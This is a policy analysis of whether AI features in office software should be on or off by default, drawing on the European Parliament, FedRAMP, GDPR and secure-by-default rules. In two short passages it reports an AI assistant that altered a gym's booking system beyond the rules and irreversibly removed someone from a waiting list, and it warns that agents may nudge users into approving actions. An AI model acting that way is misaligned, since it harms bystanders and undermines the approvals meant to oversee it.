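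In February 2026, the European Parliament's IT department disabled AI functions built into the devices issued to members, as CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns* reports. These included writing assistants, virtual assistants and webpage summaries. The Parliament's own cybersecurity and data protection staff had found that some of the functions sent data to outside companies, and they couldn't yet tell how much.

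Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* quotes the IT department as saying that until this was clear, it was "considered safer to keep such features disabled". The department described the restriction as temporary and left email and calendars alone. This was a late deployment decision, but its terms were sensible because the department named the functions, gave a reason and said what it needed to know before reconsidering.

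Members and staff still wanted to use AI after the February decision. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July about 2,100 people at the Parliament, roughly 20% of staff, used it every day. Committee chairs complained that members were using it to draft amendments, some of which cited laws that didn't exist. The Parliament was by then testing its own platform, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral, so that people would stop pasting draft laws into public chatbots. There is no evidence that the February decision pushed people towards those chatbots.

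In November the Parliament's president told members not to rely on AI to draft laws, while the Parliament was preparing new rules on the use of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). It is unclear whether the built-in features are back on.

### Who noticed and how long it took

The table compares the five rollouts.

| Rollout | Initial setting | Who objected | What changed | Time taken | Latest position |
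|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat's My AI, 2023 | On for everyone | Users, a journalist, the ICO | Snap revised its risk assessment | 13 months from general launch | ICO closed its case in May 2024 |
| Windows Recall, 2024 | On by default, as planned | Security researchers, the ICO | Microsoft made it opt-in and improved its security | 18 days from announcement | On general release since April 2025, as an opt-in feature |
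| Apple's news summaries, 2024 | Opt-in | The BBC, Reporters Without Borders | Apple suspended them | About five weeks from the BBC's complaint | Returned in September 2025 with a choice for users |
| Instagram tagging in Muse Image, 2026 | On for adults' public accounts | Users, an actors' union, Public Citizen | Meta withdrew the feature | Three days from launch | Withdrawn, but Muse Image remains |
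| Built-in AI at the European Parliament, 2026 | Available on official devices | The Parliament's own IT and security staff | They disabled it | Not known | Parliament preparing new rules on AI |

People noticed problems quickly when they could see the result. The BBC could read a false headline above its own name, and Instagram users could see what the new feature did. The Copilot fault was harder to notice because a summary that drew on a confidential email looked like any other summary, and an employee who didn't know about her company's policy had no reason to report it.

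Researchers found problems that ordinary users could not have seen, such as the way Recall stored its text. They found them before anyone was harmed because they had obtained the software before its release. An online service is harder to examine in advance, since the supplier may switch it on for customers the day outsiders first see it.

The ICO was the slowest of these critics, but it alone could demand Snap's internal risk assessment and threaten to stop Snap from processing British users' data. A journalist could show that My AI gave a teenager bad advice, but could not require Snap to explain what it had considered before launch.

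Publicity also made a difference. Meta gave way in three days after a well-known actor and a union had told large audiences to opt out. An accountancy firm that was getting poor email summaries would have to contact its supplier's support desk, which might treat the complaint as one customer's problem. The Copilot fault shows that even several complaints may not lead to a prompt public warning.

Nobody can estimate from these cases how risky default-on features are. Suppose a group of 1,000 default-on features produces 20 serious faults, and a group of 1,000 opt-in features also produces 20. If journalists report half the faults in the default-on group, because those reach more people, and a tenth of the faults in the opt-in group, the public hears about ten default-on cases and two opt-in cases. Default-on features then look five times as dangerous, though the risk is the same in both groups.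 The cases also leave out features that worked well and faults that nobody noticed, and there is no reliable count of either.

### What a decision beforehand could have prevented

REI's experience is the clearest example of harm that a deployment decision could have prevented. If Meta had asked first, REI's marketing team could have tried the tool on a few photographs or declined it. REI unenrolled as soon as it understood what had happened, which suggests it would have had doubts from the start.

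Deciding whether to deploy the assistant could also have prevented much of the harm from old permissions. The company with the redundancy plan could have checked its shared folders before switching the assistant on, or tried it with a few employees first to see what it found. This would have worked only if somebody had thought to check, because an organisation that opts in on the strength of a sales presentation, without checking, would expose the same plan.

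The European Parliament disabled AI functions on lawmakers' devices before any known harm. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* classes the case as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but had not occurred. The IT department may have prevented a leak, or the functions may have sent out nothing important. Switching them off without knowing was reasonable because the department couldn't recall data once it had left.

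An opt-in setting would probably have reduced the number of organisations exposed to the Copilot email fault, but it would not have protected those that used Copilot Chat, because the fault was in Microsoft's code. The same is true of flaws that let hidden instructions misdirect an assistant.

When an AI feature harms someone other than its user, it matters who gets to opt in. Apple asked iPhone owners to opt in, which did not protect the BBC. On Instagram, the people making images chose to use the tool, but the people in the images had to object. An opt-in would have met most of the union's complaint if it had been given to account owners, but none of it if given to image makers. Similarly, when an employer agrees to AI summaries of its email, the clients who wrote the emails have usually not agreed to them.

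Testing before deployment can also miss rare errors. Suppose one email summary in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. An organisation that checks 100 summaries has about a 10% chance of finding at least one mistake, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But if 500 employees each read ten summaries a day, they will see about five serious mistakes daily. Even an organisation that decides carefully whether to deploy will therefore discover many mistakes only afterwards, and it depends on its employees to spot them and know whom to tell.

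## Rules that require notice or fix the initial setting

Employees are more likely to catch an AI feature's mistakes if someone has told them it has arrived. Some rules therefore require suppliers to announce a change before they make it. Others fix a product's initial setting, which also protects customers who never read announcements.

### How FedRAMP sorts changes

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. A supplier used to need permission to make significant changes to a certified service. Under the process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, officials from the agencies that used the service reviewed and approved each request.

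FedRAMP came to see this as a "devastating bottleneck". Its *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a draft from April 2025, argued that the process slowed the adoption of new technology and encouraged suppliers to run separate versions for the government. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that suppliers could notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking for approval. The new process was optional, and according to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*, a supplier could adopt it only if all its current agency customers agreed.

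On 24 June 2026 FedRAMP made notification part of its Consolidated Rules for 2026. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a supplier first decides whether a change is significant, which broadly means likely to have a real effect on security or privacy. A change that would move the service to a different certification class needs a new assessment, while a routine change, such as a normal security patch, needs no notice. The supplier then decides whether any other significant change is "transformative". If it isn't, it is "adaptive".

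A new AI capability is transformative if it affects federal customers' data differently from existing services, for example by sending the data to a new outside company or training a model on it. Adding a model to an AI service that the government has already approved is adaptive if it doesn't expose the data to new services. The table shows what the supplier must do in each case.

| Step | Transformative change | Adaptive change |
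|---|---|---|
| Announce initial plans | At least 30 business days before starting | Not required |
| Announce final plans | At least 10 business days before starting | Not required |
| Report that the change is finished | Within 5 business days | Within 10 business days, with any new risks |
| Report the results of checks | Within 5 business days of completing them | No separate report |
| Update user guides | Within 30 business days of finishing | No deadline |

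Suppose a supplier wants to start adding AI summaries to agencies' email on Monday 3 May 2027 and classes the change as transformative. It must announce the plan by 22 March, with a summary of the likely security effects, and confirm the details by 19 April. In each notice, the supplier must explain the reason for the change, how it affects customers and which settings they have to configure. It must also include its analysis of the effects and name the person who approved the change.

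Thirty business days is about six weeks, long enough for a monthly review board to meet even if it needs papers a week ahead. A board that meets every 90 days and needs the same lead time would have only a 39% chance of meeting in that period.

### The supplier chooses the category

Microsoft didn't offer the OpenAI-run models in its government clouds. If it had, the change would probably have been transformative, because agencies' prompts would have gone to a new company. Offering GPT-5.6 through Azure would probably have been adaptive, because Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models there. In that case, an agency might have learned about the new model two weeks after its staff started using it.

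FedRAMP deals with security, so its AI examples depend mostly on where data go. But a new model that is worse at summarising medical evidence would be a serious problem for a benefits agency even if no data went anywhere new. A supplier should class a change as transformative if it alters the service's "risk profile", which might cover adding an agent that can send letters by itself. However, a supplier could reasonably read the example about adding models as permission to report an ordinary model change after making it.

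The supplier also decides for itself which category a change belongs to. A draft from May 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, called the supplier "solely responsible" for this choice. The final rules require suppliers to explain their choice in each notice and keep records that FedRAMP can ask to see. They recommend an outside assessor for transformative changes only where the security decisions need human judgement.

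A supplier has a reason to label a change "adaptive", because a "transformative" change requires a six-week wait. FedRAMP can discourage this somewhat, since it can delay a supplier's changes or require advance approval as part of a formal plan to correct the supplier's failings. In an emergency, suppliers can skip advance notice but must send all the required information afterwards.

The rules don't yet apply to most existing services. They cover three of FedRAMP's four certification classes and two routes to certification. On the newer route, 20x, suppliers seeking a first certification have had to follow them since 4 July 2026. Suppliers that already have one must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until their first independent assessment that starts after that date. On the older route, Rev5, the rules apply to new and existing services from 1 January 2027, with a grace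 period until 1 June.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives the same January date for everyone involved, and the amendments listed in FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) up to 1 December do not change the notice periods. It is too early to know how suppliers will classify AI features or whether agencies will act on the notices.

### The opt-out that FedRAMP removed

FedRAMP's first draft was much closer to a default-off rule. It would have required suppliers to get an independent assessor's agreement and discuss the plan with agencies at two monthly meetings before making a transformative change. It also recommended that suppliers automatically opt agencies out of such changes "where possible and appropriate". If a change was opt-in, the notice had to explain how an agency could accept it.

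By 1 December 2025, FedRAMP had replaced this recommendation with a requirement. *Significant Change Notifications* (2025) required suppliers to let agencies opt out of transformative changes "whenever feasible". But an agency that did nothing would now get the change, whereas under the first draft it would have kept the old service if the supplier followed the recommendation.

The right to opt out no longer appears in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2026), which includes revisions up to April, or in the final rules from June. FedRAMP's *Documentation Changelog* (2026) describes a major reworking of the rules in February as making, in general, "no significant changes to the guidance itself", and doesn't mention the opt-out. FedRAMP also loosened the emergency exception over the same period. Suppliers could previously use it only if "absolutely necessary".

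FedRAMP's likely reason is one it gave in its first draft, that no single agency should block improvements to a service that other agencies share. That is a good argument against giving each agency a veto, but a weaker one against an opt-out, because one agency can often switch a feature off without affecting the others. Where it can't, the words "whenever feasible" already excused the supplier from offering an opt-out.

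Agencies might try to recover the right by contract. The April 2025 draft left this possible, since it didn't override agreements between agencies and suppliers. But in May, FedRAMP (2026) published a preview of the rules for agencies, which barred them from adding security requirements unless the agency head or a delegate found a "demonstrable need". FedRAMP's changelog refers to the same rule in the final version. It is unclear whether requiring an off switch for an AI feature would count as adding a security requirement, and an agency could argue that the switch concerns accuracy or privacy instead.

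### What notice can achieve

An agency that gets a notice but has no off switch can still prepare. It can warn staff, restrict which folders the feature can read, test it on invented cases and update its register of AI uses. It can also raise concerns with the supplier, which may change the plan if several agencies raise the same one. If the concerns are serious enough that the agency might stop using the service, the May preview recommends telling the supplier and requires the agency to tell FedRAMP.

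Changing providers to avoid a new feature is seldom realistic. An agency that expects a new email feature to cause $50,000 of harm will stay with its provider if moving would cost $2 million. If advance notice lets the agency halve the harm through warnings and tighter permissions, the notice is worth $25,000, less the cost of preparing. If the agency could also switch the feature off for $500 of staff time, the notice would be worth $49,500. In this example, being able to refuse the feature adds at least $24,500 to the value of notice.

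A notice helps only if someone at the agency reads it. FedRAMP lets suppliers choose how to notify customers, as long as they document the method, and most of those that tried the process early sent an email and posted a copy. Suppliers must also list transformative changes in quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). An agency that missed the first notice could learn of the feature there, though it may have been running for weeks by then.

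Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer and has general permission to use subprocessors must tell the customer before adding a new one, so that the customer can object. The GDPR sets no minimum notice period and doesn't specify what happens after an objection. Microsoft's standard data terms let a customer who objects cancel the affected service without penalty. For a company that runs its whole office on Microsoft 365, that option is similar to the agency's $2 million choice.

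### Notice clauses in contracts

Vought's memorandum for the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advises federal agencies to consider, "where relevant", requiring notice before a supplier adds AI features to a system under contract. OMB's previous memorandum, from September 2024, told purchasing officials to require that notice and, before "accepting the contractor's proposed integration", to decide whether the agency could manage the risks. Presumably the agency could also decline the change. Neither memorandum covers common commercial products with embedded AI, so a supplier could add AI features to an agency's word processor without either notice clause applying.

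Vought also encourages agencies to make suppliers return to the previous version if a new one performs below an agreed standard. This could partly replace a right to refuse, provided the agency has set a standard and measures performance against it. For example, an agency that has never measured how many dates its email summaries leave out would struggle to prove that the new version leaves out more.

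In California, the bidder or contractor must give notice, and an agency notified of possible generative AI must have its chief information officer assess the risk, according to the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025). An email to an administrator usually doesn't trigger such a review.

Some contracts also treat an unanswered request as a refusal. Law Insider, a database of contract language, lists ten agreements in which the seller must disclose products that use AI and may not use them without the state's written authorisation. The drawback is that the state may wait months for a harmless spelling tool if officials are too busy to reply.

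Smaller governments may not have a lawyer who can write these terms. San José started the GovAI Coalition after suppliers hesitated to tell it how their products handled privacy and data, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. The GovAI Coalition (2024) published model contract terms and a fact sheet on which suppliers describe their AI. A fact sheet can become out of date with the next product update, so a city also needs a contract term requiring the supplier to report new features.

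Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists the coalition's terms among several models, but warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. It suggests that buyers of off-the-shelf products compare the supplier's standard terms with what they need. If those terms don't require the supplier to give notice of AI features, a city that checks them at least knows it has to watch for the features itself.

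### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR governs the initial setting rather than notice. It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to process by default only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The UK kept the rule when it left the EU.

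A company is normally the controller of the data in its email, and the supplier processes that data on its behalf. The company therefore has to justify any AI summaries the supplier switches on. In its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises organisations that use off-the-shelf software to switch off functions that have no legal basis or don't fit the intended purpose. The GDPR encourages software producers to make compliance easier, but Article 25 doesn't bind them unless they are controllers themselves.

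Article 25 doesn't ban suppliers from switching on AI features by default, before an organisation has decided to use them. An employer that wants email summaries can argue that a model has to read the emails to produce them. An employer that never decided it wanted summaries has a weaker case, because it has no purpose of its own by which to judge what is necessary. In effect, complying with Article 25 involves making something like a deployment decision.

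Regulators can order an organisation to change its settings and fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million for breaches of Article 25, after outsiders had used Facebook's contact search tools to collect data on about 533 million people. In September 2023 the commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts had been public by default in 2020.

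TikTok had made the accounts of users under 16 private by default in January 2021, more than two and a half years before the fine. The threat of a penalty may have contributed, but bad publicity may have too. These cases also concern what strangers could see, which Article 25 covers most clearly. No regulator appears to have fined an employer under that article for leaving on an AI feature that a supplier added.

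There is better evidence about the effect of starting with data collection off. Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie notices on a German website for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to tracking by other companies if they had to select it themselves. EU law treats cookies partly under separate rules, but a requirement to start with tracking off could evidently have a very large effect, and it also gives websites a strong reason to steer visitors into turning tracking on.

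The UK's Children's Code, which applies data protection law to online services that children are likely to use, requires high-privacy settings by default unless the supplier has a compelling reason not to use them. In a 2024 report, Steve Wood counted more than 100 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. The number peaked in 2021, when the code took full effect. This timing suggests that the code may have prompted some of the changes, although the companies faced other pressures that year and Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code.

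European privacy law may also explain some of the regional defaults in office software. But the GDPR can't explain all of them, because Google also leaves Gmail's "smart features" off by default in Japan.

### The ban on universal default passwords

Since 29 April 2024, regulations under the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have banned universal default passwords in consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, such as cameras, doorbells and speakers. Each device must have a unique password or one set by the user. Importers and distributors also have duties, which helps when the manufacturer is abroad.

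The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law. It can order a company to stop selling a product or to recall it, and can impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An inspector can check compliance fairly easily by buying two cameras and comparing their passwords. An inspector could similarly test an AI feature by opening a new account, but that wouldn't show whether the supplier had switched the feature on for existing customers.

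The evidence that default passwords cause harm is strong. In 2016 the Mirai malware controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak, and it spread largely by trying a short list of factory passwords. There is much less evidence about the effect of banning them, and no published study appears to separate that effect from other changes in security. The ban covers products that companies supply after it took effect, so older cameras can keep their default passwords. If households replace a fifth of their cameras each year, 64% of the old ones would still be in use after two years.

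The ban is also unusually easy to justify because almost nobody wants a password that strangers know, so a universal rule leaves very few people with a setting they dislike. A universal rule for AI summaries is harder to justify, since an employee who gets 200 emails a day may want them while her colleague never wants to see one.

### Secure-by-default guidance

In April 2023, security agencies in the US, the UK and several other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which they revised that October. Its broader principle is that software producers should ship products with the most important protections already on, at no extra charge. Producers have traditionally supplied "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safer, but the agencies recommend "loosening guides", which explain the risks of switching a protection off.

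The guidance is not binding. In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency persuaded 68 companies, including Microsoft and Google, to sign a related pledge. They promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as reducing default passwords and increasing the use of multi-factor authentication. The companies report their own progress and risk embarrassment at most if they fail.

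Microsoft's success in switching on multi-factor authentication for new tenants supports the principle, but it began four years before the guidance, so the guidance didn't cause it. The principle favours the safer setting, which doesn't always mean keeping a new feature off. For an AI assistant that can read every shared folder, the safer setting would be off until an administrator had checked the folders.

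The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of the principle into law. It requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to supply products in a secure default configuration, and its main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. National authorities can order a product off the market, and the largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Where appropriate, the Act also requires automatic security updates to be on by default, with an easy way to opt out, so it protects one kind of default-on change. But a supplier that bundles an AI feature with a security patch makes it harder for customers to accept one and refuse the other. Purely online services mostly fall outside the Act.

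### Proposals for AI off switches

No law in force in the EU, the UK or the US appears to require AI features in ordinary office software to be off by default. The closest laws and proposals mainly concern consumers and children.

The European Commission scheduled its Digital Fairness Act proposal for the last quarter of 2026. In its 2025 consultation, it asked about manipulative design, addictive features, personalised advertising and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A rule against manipulative design could cover an AI button that people can dismiss for only a day. But the Act would be consumer law, so it might not protect a company buying office software. The European Parliament and national governments would also have to agree on the text, which usually takes more than a year.

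In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking for stronger protection for children, including a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and a requirement to disable other addictive features by default. A 2024 New York law prohibits social media companies from showing under-18s an "addictive" feed, one that selects posts using data about the user, unless a parent consents. This is much like a default-off rule for an AI assistant, except that the child can't switch the feed on alone.

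The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Meta offered one on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps returned to the profiled feed when people closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep the user's choice, and Meta said it would appeal. The legal right to turn profiling off was therefore of limited use until a court also considered how long it stayed off.

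A default-off setting can also expire. Oracle's *Future Opt-In Expirations* lists features of its business software that customers can initially choose to switch on but that will later become mandatory. It gives the update in which each opt-in ends and indicates whether the effect on existing work will be minor or significant. Oracle gives better notice than many suppliers, and maintaining two versions of a feature indefinitely is expensive. But if a law required only that AI features be switched off at first, a supplier could comply in January and make the same feature compulsory in June.

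## Should safety rules aim at defaults or at adoption choices?

A rule on defaults controls the setting a customer gets if it does nothing, while a rule on adoption controls what the customer must do before its staff use a feature, whoever switched it on. If a supplier adds AI summaries to a clinic's email, a default rule could require the supplier to leave them off, and an adoption rule could require the clinic to assess them before nurses rely on them.

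### The case for rules on defaults

A supplier can test a feature once for all its customers. If 100,000 organisations using a program each needed three hours to review a new feature, they would spend 300,000 hours in total. The supplier could instead spend 3,000 hours on much more thorough tests and publish the results. A regulator would also have one company to inspect instead of 100,000 organisations.

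The supplier also knows which model runs, where the data goes and what failed in testing. Customers often can't find out a feature's default setting. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), an audit of AI products, found documentation of the default for only 40% of the settings and actions it examined. For opt-outs that people have to request from the company, the figure was 19%.

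Small organisations can't review every update, and larger ones often don't. TechTarget cites a February 2026 Ernst & Young poll of 500 US technology and business executives, which found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. Ernst & Young sells advice on this problem, but if the figure is roughly right, a rule aimed at adoption choices would rely on a process that many companies don't have.

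Defaults matter most to people who don't know what to change. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) makes this argument about how AI models behave without special instructions. A model asked for an angry employee's resignation letter might write it at once, or first ask whether she has savings. A confident user can ask for the other approach, but the typical user gets whatever the developer chose.

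A supplier's default setting can affect many customers. Website owners can signal that they don't want AI companies to train on their pages, and some website service providers send this signal for their customers by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) attributes between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs to such defaults. When owners had to send the signal themselves, most didn't. It is legally unsettled whether a default opt-out counts as the owner's decision. Similarly, an organisation whose AI feature is off because nobody looked at the setting hasn't decided whether to deploy it, but it also isn't running AI that nobody approved.

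Several groups want suppliers to change their defaults. In their conference talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, and Tiwari, its vice president of strategy, criticised companies for building AI agents into operating systems and browsers. According to Internet Safety Labs, they called for an end to reckless deployment and a move from opt-out to opt-in. The Learning Library summary of the talk says they also wanted agents to need developers' consent before reaching into their apps. They don't necessarily object to agents themselves, since Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* reports that Whittaker's concerns are mainly about implementation and the rush to market.

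A WIRED column, *Please Stop Making Me Opt Out of AI*, called for opt-in to be the default for "sensitive features" rather than for all features. Meta told the magazine that it had built many settings to help people make the privacy choices that were right for them. In consumer law, BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, asks the EU in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) to make businesses switch off by default any design feature that may cause addiction-like behaviour. The Chartered Governance Institute reports that many respondents to the EU's consultation supported this, while support for outright bans was more mixed.

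### The case for rules on adoption

The same AI summary feature can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. If it leaves out a client's preferred shade of blue at a design studio, somebody has to send another email, but if it leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy at a clinic, the patient could die. The supplier sends the same feature to both and may not know which customer is the clinic.

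EU legislators used this reasoning when they gave duties to deployers. *Recital 93* of the EU AI Act states that deployers are "best placed to understand" how a high-risk system will be used in practice. They know more about the people it may affect, including vulnerable people, so they can find risks that the developer missed.

A local decision can also make somebody responsible, as the EU AI Act's oversight duty does for high-risk systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. A practice manager who has to sign off on the email summaries also has a good reason to check a few first.

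Adoption rules apply whether the AI was on by default or someone chose to use it. A default-off rule doesn't protect patients when a clinic switches a feature on after a sales presentation, or when a doctor pastes their notes into a free chatbot. US hospitals probably had to decide to use sepsis models, yet they commonly introduced them without testing them locally.

But an approval can go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on that agent. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to it and uses its access to change contracts and approve payments. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) similarly argues that a person who agrees to share her personal data can't foresee what AI systems will later predict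 from it, or how those predictions may limit her options.

An adoption rule would have to require a new decision when a feature changes substantially. The organisation would usually need the supplier to tell it about the change, so even a rule aimed at customers would have to place some duties on suppliers.

### Delay, ignored prompts and definitions

Both kinds of rule can delay useful features. If AI summaries would save each of 50 employees ten minutes a week, a firm that takes 13 weeks to approve them loses about 108 hours of work. The delay can be more serious for a feature that protects people, such as an AI filter that detects fraudulent email.

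The loss may be smaller than the average suggests, because the people who would gain most are the most likely to change the default. Carroll and colleagues show that a default at one end of the range of people's needs is sometimes better than one in the middle, because it pushes the people it suits worst to change it quickly, while the others can wait for a convenient moment. If email summaries are off by default, an employee who gets 200 emails a day may ask for them on the first morning, while a colleague who gets five loses little by never asking. This works less well if people procrastinate badly.

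If people are asked for approval more often, they may read each request less carefully. An administrator who gets two prompts a year may read both, but one who gets 200 may approve them all without reading, including the one for an agent that can delete files. Agents that need approval for each action make this worse. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that an agent might also subtly nudge its user towards approving.

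Reminders may not help much either. Carroll and colleagues looked at a survey posted to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their company's pension plan. The survey covered their savings and when they planned to join. Four of the 123 people who replied (3.3%) joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. The evidence is weak because so few people replied, but it gives no sign that thinking about the decision led them to act.

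A rule about "AI features" also needs to define them. The definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Recital 72* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes spam filters that learn from examples, so a law that used the definition to switch off every AI feature by default would switch off those filters too. A law limited to generative AI would not affect the filters but could miss a system that ranks job applicants.

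It may be easier to base the rule on what a feature does. If software can send letters without approval, the recipients face much the same risk whether it uses a language model or a long list of fixed rules. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises organisations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks, because the distinction between AI and other security risks "increasingly disappears" as they build AI into their work.

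### A model of the choice

A simple model can show when default-on does more good than default-off. The numbers here are invented.

Let h be the share of organisations that would lose from the feature, and L the loss to each of them. The rest would each gain G. Let a be the share of organisations that would change a wrong setting, and assume that changing it causes them no loss.

Under default-on, every organisation that benefits has the feature, but so do the harmed organisations that don't switch it off. The average value per organisation is

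(1 − h)G − (1 − a)hL

Under default-off, the feature is on only where an organisation would benefit and switches it on, so the average value is

a(1 − h)G

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

(1 − a)[(1 − h)G − hL]

Default-on is therefore better when (1 − h)G exceeds hL. The share that would correct a wrong setting, a, affects how much the choice of default matters but not which default is better. If everyone would correct a wrong setting, the two defaults are equally good.

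Suppose one organisation in ten would lose from the feature (h = 0.1), the others would each gain 1, and one in ten of those with the wrong setting would correct it. The two defaults are equally good when each harmed organisation loses 9. If the loss is 5, the average net gain per organisation is 0.45 with default-on and 0.09 with default-off. If the loss is 20, the average is −0.9 with default-on and still 0.09 with default-off.

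The model can also include an active choice. Suppose every organisation has to choose, choosing reduces the value each one gets by 0.1, and one in five chooses wrongly and never corrects the mistake. The table compares the average values.

| Loss to each harmed organisation | Default-on | Default-off | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 20 | −0.90 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
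| 40 | −2.70 | 0.09 | −0.18 |

With these numbers, default-on is best when the loss is below 4, an active choice is best between 4 and about 26, and default-off is best above that. If a mistake can be catastrophic and a fifth of the answers are wrong, even an active choice is too risky.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only gains and losses to customers. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* described an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed someone else from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user hadn't explicitly approved the action, but it achieved what the user wanted. The model would count the user's gain but leave out the loss to the person removed from the list.

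Harm to outsiders can change which default is better. If each harmed organisation loses 5 and people outside it lose another 5, the total loss of 10 exceeds the break-even of 9, so default-off is better. Counting only the organisations' own losses would favour default-on.

The model also assumes that an organisation avoids the whole loss by switching the feature off. That is reasonable if the harm is a badly written summary, but an organisation can't recall client files once the feature has sent them to another company. Suppose half of all organisations would correct a wrong setting, but the harm happens on the first day. Default-on then gives 0.9 − 0.1L, because switching the feature off later prevents nothing. Default-off gives 0.45, because half of those who would benefit switch it on. The break-even loss falls from 9 to 4.5. It falls to the same level if the harmed organisations never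 notice the harm, which is plausible for small ones with no IT staff.

One argument for switching features on by default is that people may discover they like a feature only by using it. Some Google users found that they liked Bing when researchers paid them to try it. But an organisation can also learn this from a small trial. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends deploying agents in phases, giving them more access and independence as people come to understand the agents' limits. A clinic could try an agent with one receptionist before giving it to twelve.

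Correcting a setting also takes no effort in the model, which is unrealistic. Some organisations keep a setting that harms them because of the effort of finding and changing it, so a real default-on feature may do worse than it does in the model.

### Off by default only for riskier features

A law could limit its off-by-default requirement to features that act without approval, read sensitive data, or send data to a company that doesn't already have it.

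A suitable low-risk test case is an AI summary field in a design studio's database of paint samples, assuming the summaries stay with companies that already handle the studio's data. *Imposing AI* reports that Notion, a program for notes and databases, includes an "AI Summary" field by default in new databases. The high-risk test case is an agent in a clinic's email that reads patients' messages and moves their appointments.

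Under this rule, the summary field could stay on and the studio would have nothing to do. The objection in *Imposing AI* that the extra computing harms the environment would still apply, but it calls for a rule on energy more than one on safety. The booking agent would start switched off because it acts and reads health information. This is consistent with *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, which recommends that an agent not start tasks by default, and that it wait for the user or decline the task if she isn't there to decide. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out the booking agent.

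The condition about sensitive data is the hardest to apply. If the clinic puts patients' notes in the same kind of database, the summary field becomes risky without any change to the software. The supplier could ask customers during setup whether they handle health, financial or legal records, or rely on labels that customers put on their files. Email is harder still, because nearly every inbox contains something sensitive. A rule strict enough to switch off AI summaries in the clinic would also switch them off in almost every other office. By contrast, a supplier can easily tell whether its own software sends letters or whether it has hired a new company to process data.

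The rule should apply again when an update adds an ability. If the paint database gains a button that emails the summary to a client, the button can stay on, because a person still has to press it. If an update lets the software email clients by itself, that function should be off by default. The supplier would classify its own features, as it does under FedRAMP, so a regulator would need to check some of those decisions.

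This design prevents the booking agent from starting while the practice manager is on holiday, but when she returns she can switch it on without testing it.

### An active choice by the administrator

The supplier could instead require an administrator to answer yes or no before the feature becomes available. *Who sets the consent signal?* points out that such a prompt records an explicit decision, which a default with a notice doesn't. It gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which asks the owners of new websites about AI training. Governments also require choices without setting a default. Carroll and colleagues note that drivers generally have to buy insurance before registering a car, but the government doesn't choose their policy.

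The prompt for the booking agent could state what the agent can read and change, and which companies receive the data. It could also include a field for the name of the person responsible. That person should probably be someone who understands the clinic's patients, because a small clinic's administrator may be an outside IT contractor who has never dealt with them. If nobody responds to the prompt, the agent should stay off.

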